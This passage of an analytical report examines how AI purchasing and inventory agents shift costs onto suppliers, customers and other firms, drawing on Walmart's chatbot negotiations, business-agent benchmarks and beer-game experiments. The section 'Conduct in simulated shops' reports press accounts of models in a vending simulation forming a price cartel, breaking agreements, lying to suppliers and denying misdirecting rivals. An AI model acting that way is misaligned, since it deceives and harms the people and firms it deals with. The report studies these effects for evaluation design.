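The two buyers in each row place identical firm orders, so order variance doesn't show any difference between them. Even at f = 0.2, the supplier faces nearly twice as much nervousness if the buyer doesn't share its planned corrections. An agent that replaces a planner and raises f from 0.5 to 1 at least triples the nervousness.

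Smoothing also reduces nervousness when high demand tends to persist, but it can increase nervousness for some lead times when demand tends to alternate strongly between high and low.

An agent that plans more often could make the problem worse, since each new plan can produce a new forecast. A language model that gives different answers to the same question might also revise its forecast when nothing has changed. The cost of these revisions is hard to estimate in money. Li and Disney found no established cost function for nervousness, so they measured its effects on stock and capacity costs instead. An evaluator can at least save every forecast, which companies may otherwise overwrite each week.

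### Later payment

A company can also shift costs to suppliers by taking longer to pay them. Pactum sells software that negotiates with suppliers by chat on a buyer's behalf. According to Pactum's *Campaigns Agents*, a page advertising the software, Walmart used it to extend payment terms by an average of 35 days across thousands of suppliers. The page gives the share of suppliers that agreed as 72 per cent in one place and 68 per cent in another. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats that Walmart extended its terms this way, but it cites Pactum's website, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim.

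Reports differ on how much Walmart saves by using a chatbot to negotiate with suppliers. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (2023) reports average savings of 3 per cent, citing Pactum, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (2023) gives an average of 7 to 10 per cent. The figures may cover different contracts. Where a saving is simply a lower price for the same goods, the supplier loses what Walmart gains. The MIT Sloan article adds that suppliers received better termination conditions, earlier payment or opportunities for growth in return, which would reduce their loss or turn it into a gain.

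Later payment can make the two firms poorer together, because they may borrow at different rates. The supplier has to finance its sales for the extra days:

yearly cost to the supplier = yearly sales to the buyer × extra days / 365 × supplier's borrowing rate

Suppose a supplier sells goods worth 1,000,000 a year to a buyer that can borrow at 4 per cent. Extending the payment terms by 35 days moves about 95,900 in cash from the supplier to the buyer and saves the buyer about 3,840 a year in interest. The supplier's cost depends on its own borrowing rate.

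| Supplier's borrowing rate | Supplier's cost per year | Buyer's gain per year | Net loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,840 | 3,840 | 0 |
| 10% | 9,590 | 3,840 | 5,750 |
| 20% | 19,180 | 3,840 | 15,340 |

At 10 per cent interest, the extension costs the supplier almost 1 per cent of its sales to this buyer. If the supplier's profit margin is 5 per cent, that is about a fifth of its profit on those sales. The buyer's finance team may well report the 95,900 in cash, which is 25 times the interest the buyer saves each year.

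The cost to a supplier that can't borrow may be the orders it has to turn down. Treasury & Risk's *Walmart wins a 2021 Alexander Hamilton Award* (2021) quotes a Walmart manager as saying that many smaller suppliers had almost no access to capital early in the pandemic and that a few asked for different payment terms. A supplier may also pass the cost upstream by delaying payments to its own suppliers.

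Negotiating earlier payment can lower the two companies' joint costs when the supplier pays more to borrow than the buyer does. If the supplier borrows at 10 per cent and the buyer at 4 per cent, paying 35 days sooner costs the buyer 0.38 per cent of the invoice and is worth 0.96 per cent to the supplier. Any discount between those two figures leaves both better off. Pactum says its agent offers discounts for early payment as part of the bargaining. Whether the software raises or lowers joint costs therefore depends largely on what the buyer asks it to achieve. Pactum's later post *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026) describes moving every supplier to payment terms set by the buyer, and gives the benefit as working capital for the buyer.

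Early-payment discounts can also provide evidence of what waiting costs a supplier. Walmart has a programme that lets suppliers offer a discount to be paid sooner. A supplier that gives up 1 per cent to be paid 35 days early accepts an annual rate of about 10.5 per cent, so waiting presumably costs it at least that much. As in the semiconductor study, the cost is inferred from what a supplier does, but here it is measured in money. The evidence is weaker for suppliers that don't use the programme, since some may have cheaper credit and others may not be able to afford the discount.

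The published figures are not enough to calculate the cost that Walmart's negotiations shifted onto suppliers. They leave out the original payment terms, the value of the purchases involved and the suppliers' borrowing rates. They also don't show how many suppliers returned to early payment at a discount, whether prices later rose, or what human negotiators would have achieved with the same suppliers. Pactum reports that 82 per cent of suppliers in Walmart's payment-terms campaign preferred negotiating with its software rather than a person, but those suppliers could still have borne the cost of waiting the extra 35 days for payment.

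## What benchmarks of business agents count and leave out

Walmart's figures omit the suppliers' costs, probably in part because neither Walmart nor Pactum sees the suppliers' books. The designers of a benchmark, a standard task for comparing AI models, write the suppliers and customers into the simulation themselves, so they could keep accounts for each one. In most recent benchmarks where an agent runs a shop or reorders stock, they keep accounts only for the agent's own business.

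*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts a model in charge of an electronics importer's orders for 26 weeks. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year in an online store that buys each item only after a customer has ordered it. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run up to four online stores and bargain with suppliers. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 vending machines over 180 days. Vending-Bench 2, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, simulates a year in a vending-machine business, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Of the six, only AIM-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, adds up costs across several firms, in its version of the beer game.

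| Benchmark | What the main score counts | Suppliers and customers | Are their costs recorded? | Limits on capacity | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOCKTAKE | Importer's total cost, relative to two ordering rules | Random processes that the agent can't influence | No | 100 units per weekly order | 1 per model on each of 50 histories |
| MerchantBench | Store's final net assets | Random rules based on data from a Chinese wholesale site | No, but the store pays fines and refunds | Supplier's stock can run out and refills over time | 3 per model and agent framework |
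| E-Commerce Bench | Year-end money, including sums the platform still holds | Fixed bargaining rules for suppliers, a demand formula for customers | No | Suppliers leave after a hidden number of orders | 5 per model |
| AutoVend | Final cash plus unexpired stock at cost | A delivery delay for the supplier, random demand for customers | No | 200 units per machine, no stated limit for the supplier | 3 per model |
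| Vending-Bench 2 | Accumulated balance | Language models as suppliers, model-generated demand figures | Not in the main score | Not given in Epoch AI's description | 5 per model |
| AIM-Bench, beer game | Stock and backlog cost of all tiers | Language models in the tiers, a demand series for customers | Yes, as one total | A tier can receive only what its supplier has | Not stated |

Small differences between these rules can affect suppliers. E-Commerce Bench gives no credit for unsold stock at the end of the year, so an agent does best to run its stock down in December and stop ordering. AutoVend values unsold stock at cost, which removes most of that incentive.

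### Bunched orders in STOCKTAKE

STOCKTAKE charges the importer for freight, stock, missed sales and a few emergency measures. Deb and Krishnan convert the total into a skill score:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of strong rule)

The simple rule is an order-up-to policy that ignores all warning signs. The strong rule uses the same weekly reports as the agent to estimate the hidden state of the port, the supplier, the freight market and three other factors. It then chooses the action that does best on average across about 200 simulated futures. In one case, the simple rule cost $9,101, the strong rule $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26.

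Suppose the importer sells 20 units a week. Sea freight costs $7.20 per unit this week and will cost $16 for the next four weeks. Both are price levels in the benchmark. The agent can order 100 units now, the most the rules allow, and then nothing until freight is cheap again. It can also lock in the current freight rate for several weeks at no charge.

The benchmark has no account for the supplier, so the last row below uses the labour prices from the earlier comparison of a planner and an agent, which were 4 per unit in regular time and 6 in overtime. The supplier makes goods to order and can make 20 units a week in regular time.

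| Cost over five weeks, in dollars | Order 20 a week | Order 100 now | Lock the rate, order 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 1,424 | 720 | 720 |
| Extra holding cost | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **Importer's total** | **1,424** | **920** | **720** |
| **Supplier's labour** | **400** | **880** | **400** |

Ordering 100 units at once saves the importer $504. In the case above, where the two rules are $2,169 apart, that saving would add 0.23 to the skill score. The supplier makes 80 units in overtime, then pays idle staff for four weeks, and loses $480, so the two firms together gain only $24.

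Locking the rate saves the importer even more, and the supplier keeps its steady orders. An agent that found the best action would spare the supplier, but only because that action also suits the importer. The lock may also shift the cost to the carrier. If the carrier could have sold the space at $16, it loses the same 704 that the importer saves, and the benchmark doesn't count this loss either. In the tests, GPT-5.4 never locked the rate in 87 per cent of the histories with a freight spike.

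The supplier's loss doesn't affect the importer later, because the supplier's health follows a random process that doesn't depend on the agent's orders. Deb and Krishnan had a good reason for this design, which exposes every model to exactly the same shocks and makes the strong rule possible to calculate. But a real supplier might respond to repeated losses by raising prices, delivering late or going out of business.

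Bunching orders is even cheaper in AutoVend. Placing an order is free, and the warehouse charges 0.03 yuan per unit per day. An agent that buys ten days' stock at once, instead of ordering daily, holds each unit 4.5 days longer on average and pays about 0.14 yuan more per unit in storage. Apart from this charge and the risk that goods expire, little in the score discourages large batches.

InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 stock-control tasks, doesn't charge agents for the goods they order. Under the scoring rule described in *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent earns a fixed amount for each unit sold and pays a fixed amount for each unit left over each week. In a third of the tasks, about three in ten orders never arrive. The agent loses possible sales but pays nothing for the missing goods, so it can order extra as insurance at someone else's expense.

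Even so, the score gives the agent some reason to keep its orders steady, because several large orders may get through and arrive together. Liu and colleagues' system uses a rule that caps each order, so that one lost delivery doesn't trigger a huge replacement order. Choosing this rule raised the score by 2.3 per cent in the tasks with unreliable supply.

### Hard bargaining in E-Commerce Bench

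In E-Commerce Bench, each supplier has a hidden floor, the lowest price at which it will sell, and fixed rules for making concessions. A language model only puts its decisions into words. Fan and colleagues score bargaining with honest suppliers as:

negotiation score = (market price − price paid) / (market price − supplier's floor)

One supplier, Ridge Express, asks 149.81 yuan for a product with a market price of 199.75 and a floor of 101.27. An agent that accepts the first offer scores 0.51, and one that pays the floor price scores 1. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score across all its deals, 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 had the lowest, 0.596. An agent with those scores on the Ridge Express product would pay about 120 and 141 yuan, respectively.

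Compared with Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 would save its owner about 21 yuan per unit, and Ridge Express would receive that much less. If the quantity stayed the same, G would equal E and the chain would gain nothing. The benchmark counts the whole amount as skill, which is fair from the shop owner's point of view. The negotiation score also implies how much of the bargaining range the supplier kept, which was about 19 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7 and 40 per cent with Kimi K2.6. Because the score gives small and large deals equal weight, it can't show how much money suppliers lost.

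Erratic orders don't affect the lowest price per unit that the supplier will accept, which stayed the same across all 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers. A real supplier with staff to pay would probably want more per unit for 400 units every tenth week than for 40 units every week.

Suppliers in the simulation leave the market after a hidden number of filled orders, regardless of how much they earned. An agent that always pays the floor price therefore keeps its supplier for as long as one that pays more. Because the rule counts orders rather than units, it also unintentionally rewards agents for placing fewer, larger orders, which keep a cheap supplier in the market longer.

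Agents also face little penalty for wasting suppliers' time. Sending a message to ten suppliers takes an agent as much simulated time as sending it to one. Agents never returned to 10.9 per cent of the negotiations they opened, and those negotiations do not affect the negotiation score.

The benchmark records harm done to the agent much more carefully than harm the agent does to others. Of its 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds that overcharge, deliver too little or ship defective goods, and a separate metric tracks the share of an agent's spending that goes to them.

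### Customers' losses

In the shop benchmarks, some of the customers' losses also hurt the agent, through missed sales, refunds, fines or a worse store rating. The size of these effects determines how much an agent gains by serving customers well.

In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max had the best result of any language model, with average final assets of 59,460 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same agent software, finished with 52,930. Problems such as late shipments, refunds and bad reviews affected 15.7 per cent of Qwen's orders and 9.2 per cent of Sol's. Sol sold far more, so each store had about 300 problem orders. Qwen's fines came to 1,295 yuan, or about 2 per cent of its final assets. These problems also lower a store's rating and therefore its sales, so the full penalty is larger than the fines, but it wasn't enough to put Sol ahead.

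When a customer in MerchantBench returns an item for a refund, the store pays a fine but recovers what it paid for the goods. The money presumably comes from the supplier, who then has to inspect and resell the returned item. The simulation doesn't record that cost to the supplier.

E-Commerce Bench raises the rate of returns when a store charges more than the market price. GPT-5.6 Sol's pricing added 4.46 percentage points to its return rate. It refunded 1.62 million yuan, more than any other model, but still earned the most. Its customers got their money back, but the score doesn't count the trouble of returning the goods.

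AutoVend fines the agent 1,000 yuan for every expired product it sells, which makes that kind of harm very unprofitable, but an empty machine costs the agent only the lost profit. Machines run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 were empty on about a quarter of machine-days. The agent finished with 103,000 yuan, about half as much as a rule-based system, so in this case neglecting customers also lowered its score.

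The STOCKTAKE results suggest the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 had a skill of 0.49 but ran short of stock in about 30 per cent of weeks when at least one hidden factor was causing trouble. Grok 4.5 ran short in about 22 per cent of such weeks but had a skill of −0.13, meaning it cost more than the simple rule. Deb and Krishnan suggest that Grok and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the other model below zero, paid too much for protection against shortages. They base this on reading the agents' records, not on a full breakdown of costs. If they are right, customers probably received some of the benefit of the importer's overspending.

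### Conduct in simulated shops

Andon Labs also runs a version of Vending-Bench in which several models operate competing machines. In a test reported in July and August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on the same San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

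Claude Opus 5 won Andon Labs' vending machine simulation with $11,182. Vending Times reports this figure as the model's average balance, while *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls it profit. The latter article also reports that the model broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. Both articles are press accounts, and Vending Times relies on another outlet's report.

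Futurism describes a competition in which Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation. It sold snacks to desperate competitors at a large markup.

These acts shift costs onto different parties. A cartel takes money from customers. Secretly undercutting a cartel hurts the other sellers but gives customers a lower price, so some of the 11 broken agreements may have helped the public. A lie that gets a lower price from a supplier moves money from the supplier to the agent. In each case, the winner's balance records only the winner's own gain. The rivals' balances show how they did, but measuring how much one model cost its rivals would require rerunning the competition with a reference policy in that model's place.

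### A score that adds up every tier

AIM-Bench's beer game uses the usual team score, so an agent that cuts its own stock by leaving another tier with an equally expensive backlog doesn't improve the score. The benchmark also includes a task in which one company restocks by itself, and the same five models rank quite differently in the two tasks.

| Model | Average cost, one company | Average cost, whole beer-game chain |
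|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 20.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 542 | 30.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 649 | 21.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 14.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1,090 | 15.14 |

The two columns use different cost scales, so only the order of the models is comparable. GPT-4o was the most expensive model for a single company but the second cheapest in the chain. Gemini went from second cheapest to most expensive.

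This is weak evidence that skill at managing one firm's stock does not carry over to a supply chain. Delivery times are random in the first task and fixed in the second, and Zhao and colleagues think GPT-4o performs poorly when delivery times are uncertain. With only five models and no stated number of repeated runs, chance could also explain some of the difference.

Even a total cost for the whole supply chain doesn't show how the cost was divided between tiers, so nobody can calculate from it how much one agent shifted onto the others. The total also omits overtime and idle capacity, as the original beer game does.

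### The case for a single local score

Benchmark designers mostly want to know whether a model can do the job. Anthropic explains that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human help, and that Andon Labs created Vending-Bench to test this. A score in money suits that purpose because forgotten deliveries, unsold stock and bad prices all eventually reduce it, and anyone can use it to compare two models.

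Simple suppliers also make the comparison fairer. Fan and colleagues point out that if a language model set a supplier's prices, the prices would vary between runs, and a persuasive agent might talk the supplier into selling below its minimum price. The test would then partly measure the agent's ability to manipulate another model.

To include other firms' costs, designers would also have to make assumptions about wages, spare capacity and other customers, and these assumptions strongly affect the exported cost. Careless assumptions could change which model ranks first, and the result would be harder to interpret than a bank balance.

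A local score can therefore be good evidence of competence, especially when the benchmark includes a reference policy. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the rule-based system, and beat that system in all three runs. The difference of about 98,000 yuan estimates G for this simulated business. Other averages from only a few runs are much less informative. GPT-5.5 ranked third in E-Commerce Bench with average assets of 702,000 yuan, although it went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

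The AutoVend result doesn't show whether E was positive or negative. The agent and the rule-based system probably ordered different quantities on different days, but the simulated supplier delivers any amount at no cost to itself. An owner could reasonably choose GPT-6.1 Sol for its expected profit, but would have no basis for claiming that it also benefits suppliers or lowers the system cost.

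## Experiments that count the costs of every firm in the chain

Several groups have run the beer game with language models in every role, which lets them count stock and backlog costs at all four tiers. Most report the chain's total cost or the variance of its orders, but few report each tier's costs.

When agents replace all four players, no other firm is left in the game for them to shift costs onto, so the fall in total cost is the whole team's gain.

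### Language-model teams and student teams

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of the same language model, each of which saw only its own tier. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand each time. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of total cost divided by its mean.

| Model | Mean total cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
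|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick are effectively tied, because their mean costs differ by only 99 and each mean has a standard error of over 300. Qwen-3 4B, the small model from the variance tests described earlier, had clearly lower costs. Even its worst run cost less than the average run of the other two.

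The human benchmark comes from student teams at Georgia Tech. The paper gives their average cost over 25 weeks as 6,739, but the six teams it lists average 6,239. It leaves out a seventh team, with a cost of 79,879, as an anomaly. The six costs range from 1,583 to 14,755, and two very high ones make up most of the total. The median is 3,528, slightly lower than the costs for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's average cost per run was about the same as the best student team's cost.

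The best-known result, that agents cut costs by up to 80 per cent, is also based on the mean. It comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which the costs of eleven student teams averaged 3,207 and the best agent configuration cost 652. Compared with the median team's cost of 1,735, the reduction is 62 per cent. The mean matters to a company that wants to know its expected cost, since disastrous teams are part of the risk. But with only eleven teams, one or two bad games can change the mean substantially.

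A fixed ordering rule avoids this problem. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with two rules in a 12-week beer game where every agent tried to minimise the whole chain's cost. The table shows that cost for DeepSeek-R1, the largest model tested.

| Customer demand per week | Fixed target | Target that follows recent sales | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
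| Always 4 | 296 | 360 | 187 |
| Random, 0 to 4 | 523 | 412 | 340 |
| Random, 0 to 8 | 392 | 265 | 226 |
| Seasonal | 274 | 422 | 439 |
| Normally distributed, average 4 | 322 | 232 | 172 |

The model beat both rules in four of the five scenarios but did much worse than the fixed target when demand was seasonal. However, the fixed target was just each tier's weekly capacity, 20 cases or a little more. Sterman searched for the best target for his benchmark, but Wang and colleagues did not, so these rules are fairly easy to beat.

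### Spending caps, shared demand and wording

Long and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the agents without training them. The table shows total costs in the 20-week game. The spending cap limited how much each agent could order over the whole game. In the next column, every tier saw what customers bought that week. In the last column, the researchers told agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs.

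| Model | Unchanged | Spending cap | Customer demand shared | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 1,236 |

The last model is Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its table of costs. The text also describes the new wording's effect on advanced models as negligible, although the wording raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent.

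The original instruction asked each agent to minimise "your total supply chain costs" and then listed the holding and backlog charges for its own tier. An agent could take this to mean its own costs or the whole chain's. Companies that write such prompts can easily miss the same ambiguity.

The cap helped Qwen more in the longer game. Over 25 weeks it cut the mean cost by 22 per cent and the highest cost by 45 per cent, and lowered the coefficient of variation from 26 to 12 per cent, probably because it stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing huge orders.

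However, Long and colleagues set the cap at twice the game's total customer demand, which a real firm would have to forecast. Customers buy 184 cases over 25 weeks, so if each case costs one unit of the budget, an agent can order at most 368. If a firm set the cap too low, its agent would run out of money and leave customers waiting, so a badly chosen cap could itself shift costs onto others.

### Training on the costs of the game

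The largest improvement came when Long and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model plays a group of simulated games and learns from the differences between them. For each order, the method adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compares the total with those for the same tier and week in the group's other games. Training makes an order more likely if below-average costs followed it and less likely if above-average costs did.

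One copy of Qwen-3 4B learned from the orders of all four tiers under random demand, usually well above the standard game's 4 to 8 cases a week. A copy of the trained model then ran each tier with only local information. Over 30 runs of the standard 25-week game, the mean cost was 952, compared with 1,585 before training. The coefficient of variation fell to 13 per cent and the highest cost to 1,353. Adding a spending cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

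Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of the four tiers, using only that tier's holding and backlog costs. These models did worse than the untrained one, and extreme orders still appeared late in the game. The researchers conclude that training on local objectives fails to coordinate the chain. If they are right, this is direct evidence that agents trained only on their owners' costs can raise costs for the whole chain.

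### Did the local objective cause the failure?

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the successful run seems to have used local costs too. The paper describes its method as training on the cost of the whole system. But it reports that the best of the four kinds of reward it tested, which produced the cost of 952, scored each order by the later costs of the tier that placed it.

| Reward based on | One model learns from all four tiers | Four models, one per tier |
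|---|---|---|
| Each tier's own cost | 952 | Worse than the untrained model's 1,585 |
| Total cost of the chain | Weaker than the run that reached 952 | Not reported |

Both results in the top row come from local costs, so the objective can't explain the difference between them. In the left column, local costs even gave the better result. If the run that reached 952 did use system costs, it differed from the separate run in both the reward and the sharing of the model, so the cause would still be unclear.

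Long and colleagues argue that a shared model learns how orders at one tier affect the rest of the chain. The invented example below shows why it doesn't necessarily learn this when the rewards are local. A wholesaler places a different order in week 10 of each of four training games. Under the paper's formula, each order's weight is the average cost minus that game's cost, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A positive weight makes the order more likely.

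| Game | Wholesaler's later cost | Chain's later cost | Weight from wholesaler's cost | Weight from chain's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 700 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 120 | 600 | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 140 | 500 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 160 | 400 | −0.67 | +0.67 |

With local rewards, training favours the order in game 1, which saves the wholesaler money but costs the chain the most. The shared model also learns from the factory's high cost in that game, but training counts that cost against the factory's own order, not the wholesaler's order that caused it.

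Sharing a model can help for other reasons. The shared model learns from four times as many orders per game as a model that sees only one tier. Useful rules, such as counting goods already on order, work at every tier, so what the model learns at the factory can also steady the retailer's orders. Each tier also trains with partners that are improving in the same way. The paper doesn't report whether the separate models received extra training to make up for having less data.

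Jiang and colleagues rewarded reinforcement learning agents for each tier's own profit. One of the training methods shared a single set of parameters between the tiers, and its agents still amplified demand, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee steady orders. This is only a partial check, because the game and the kind of model were different, and the test measured the growth of order variance between tiers, not cost.

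An older beer game agent explicitly took other players' costs into account. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play one role while the other three followed fixed ordering rules. The network estimated the long-run cost of each possible adjustment to the order it had just received. After each training game, the researchers adjusted its rewards to reflect the other players' costs. When those players followed good stock rules, the agent came close to the lowest possible cost. When they ordered more like people, it did much better than a standard order-up-to policy in the same position. Whether an order is good for the chain therefore depends partly on how the other firms behave.

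James Paine reports that a locally focused agent can benefit the whole chain, so a local objective doesn't always harm the other firms. This is easiest to imagine when the agent replaces a person who overreacts. A wholesaler that stops forgetting the goods it has on order saves on its own stock, and its supplier receives steadier orders. The cost shifted onto the supplier is then negative, but only compared with the cost under the person the agent replaced.

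### Capacity is still missing

The trained model's cost of 952, like every beer game score, does not include capacity. According to the paper, no order reached 100 cases after training. This is a great improvement, but orders could still have been many times larger than the 8 cases a week that customers buy.

Suppose a factory has regular capacity for 8 cases a week, which costs $1 a case whether or not it is used, and pays $1.50 a case for overtime. If its workload alternates weekly between 16 cases and none, the factory spends $4 on overtime premiums and $8 on idle capacity every two weeks. Over 25 weeks that comes to $150, or about 16 per cent of the trained team's cost. Even an agent trained on the total cost of this game would have no direct reason to avoid that expense.

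### Autonomy and position in the chain

Trumpler and colleagues do report costs for each tier. They asked whether an agent that acts more independently has higher or lower costs, and measured independence with a score:

autonomy = a × share of tasks the agent creates itself + (1 − a) × share of tasks done without consulting the user

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The researchers wrote five versions of the agents' instructions, from one that left every decision to the user to one that let the user only watch. In 60 runs of a ten-week beer game, they varied the retailer's instructions and gave the other three agents the middle version. They did the same for each of the other tiers, for 240 runs in all.

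| Tier | Mean cost | Change in cost as autonomy goes from 0 to 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |

More autonomous distributors had lower costs, while more autonomous retailers had higher costs. The regressions don't test whether costs moved from one firm to the other, because each compares a tier's cost with that same tier's autonomy, as Trumpler and colleagues describe them. The results suggest that the effect of autonomy depends on an agent's position in the chain.

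The 60 runs that varied the distributor's instructions could also show whether it shifted costs onto the other firms. An analyst would need to compare the distributor's autonomy with the costs of the retailer, wholesaler and factory, and check whether those costs rose while the distributor's own costs fell. The paper reports no such comparison.

Even the effect of position is uncertain. The table shows the change from no autonomy to full autonomy, but actual scores ranged only from 0.33 to 0.97, and most were near the top. Across that range, the predicted changes are about −€135 for the distributor and +€44 for the retailer. Neither p-value would pass a strict correction for testing four tiers, although in a combined regression the slope changed steadily along the chain (p = 0.015).

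High costs may also lower an agent's autonomy score, because an agent with stock problems may ask the user for help more often. Comparing costs by the instructions each agent received would avoid this, since the experimenters chose the instructions. The simulated user always replied that it approved, so consulting it gave the agent no new information, and the higher costs of autonomous retailers can't be due to the loss of good human advice.

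The game's short length also limits the result. The retailer starts with 16 units, customers want 24 in the first three weeks, and a new order takes at least four weeks to arrive. The average retailer filled only 29 per cent of demand, while its starting stock alone could cover 23 per cent. The retailer's instructions could have done little to change much of that shortage.

### Sharing information between tiers

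If agents shift costs onto other tiers partly because they can't see those tiers, sharing information should help. Wang and colleagues tested this in a 24-week game by showing each agent the stock, backlog and lead time of the next tier upstream. They also varied the agents' attitude to risk between games, giving all four tiers the same attitude in any one game. Cautious agents had to put avoiding stockouts above everything else, balanced agents had to weigh stock against backlog, and risk-taking agents had to keep stock low.

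The table shows order variance first without shared information, then with it. The numbers appear to be multiples of the variance of customer demand.

| Orders placed by | Cautious agents | Balanced agents | Risk-taking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 6.1 → 4.8 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 1.5 → 2.4 |
| Wholesaler | 74 → 19 | 4.8 → 0.78 | 6.1 → 9.3 |
| Distributor | 2,389 → 37 | 13.8 → 4.5 | 20.4 → 19.9 |
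| Manufacturer | 54,216 → 378 | 109 → 6.3 | 246 → 112 |

The cautious and balanced agents differed by only a few sentences in their prompts, but without shared information, the manufacturer's orders varied about 500 times as much with the cautious agents. A company might well tell its agent never to run out of stock without considering how that affects its suppliers.

Sharing information helped the cautious and balanced teams at every tier. In the risk-taking team, it made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable and the manufacturer's less variable. A reader who saw only the manufacturer's result would see an improvement of 54 per cent and miss the loss to the wholesaler, which now receives less regular orders. These figures may be partly due to chance, because Wang and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated each game.

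Jiang and colleagues repeated each of their games 32 times, which makes their finding that sharing stock and backlog figures reduces order variance more reliable. For GPT-5, sharing reduced the mean variance by 56 per cent but the median by only 14 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to come from preventing a few extreme games. The reduction was statistically significant for all four models, but in only one of two comparable studies of people.

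The spending-cap study by Long and colleagues had different results. Sharing current customer demand cut total costs by between 7 and 38 per cent, but sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. More advanced models also did worse when given a five-week history of demand and an analysis of its volatility than when given only the current week's demand. The results may differ from those of Jiang and colleagues because the agents in that study already knew the distribution of demand, so information about other tiers was less likely to mislead them about what customers wanted. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

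### A retailer with a perfect record

Wang and colleagues reproduce one week from a game with cautious agents, including the rewards each tier had received by then. Adding up these rewards gives a rare view of how all four tiers had fared in a single game.

| Tier | Order in week 7 | Charges over seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 12 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | 60 | 156 |
| Distributor | 112 | 684 |
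| Manufacturer | 256 | 1,192 |
| **Whole chain** | | **2,032** |

The retailer ordered 12 cases every week, although its customers bought fewer than 5 on average. It never ran short and recorded no costs. The wholesaler couldn't keep up, so it ordered 36 cases a week and then 60, and each tier above it ordered still more. By week 7 the manufacturer held 240 cases in stock but owed 228, because it could ship only 20 a week.

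The rules charge 0.5 a week for each case in stock, but the retailer's printed costs match its backlog charges alone. The retailer therefore seems to have paid nothing for the extra stock that its large orders brought in, which makes its account look even better than it should.

The retailer didn't necessarily cause the whole loss of 2,032. The other three agents had the same cautious instructions, and the wholesaler turned steady orders for 12 cases into orders for 36. To find the retailer's exported cost, an experimenter would have to rerun the game with balanced instructions for the retailer and the same instructions as before for the three suppliers.

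### Mixed teams

Jiang and colleagues made this kind of substitution, but changed the model instead of its attitude to risk. They started with a team of four weaker models, either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, and replaced one with a stronger reasoning model from the same family, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 respectively. They tried the stronger model at each of the four tiers and tested teams of four stronger models.

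The all-strong teams had lower total costs and steadier orders than the all-weak ones. The researchers conclude from the experiments as a whole that self-interested agents reduce the chain's performance and that sharing information limits the damage.

Mixed teams are useful for measuring the costs that one firm's agent shifts onto the others, because only that firm switches to the stronger model and the weaker model serves as the reference policy. Repeating the comparison at each tier would also show whether the stronger model shifts more cost onto other firms from some positions in the chain than from others.

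## Evaluation designs that capture exported costs

A company can compare a new agent with its current way of ordering by swapping one for the other in a simulation, following the protocol below.

### A simulation protocol

1. List every party whose costs count. Besides direct suppliers and customers, include firms further up the chain and other buyers that depend on the same supplier.
2. Write down how each of these parties behaves and use the same rules in every run. A supplier's rules should cover its regular capacity, its wages and what it does when orders exceed capacity.
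3. Choose the reference policy before seeing any results, and give it the same information as the agent. It helps to have two: the company's present method and a simple rule with well-chosen settings.
4. Generate and save a set of demand paths, along with any random delays or breakdowns. Use different paths to train the agent or adjust its prompt.
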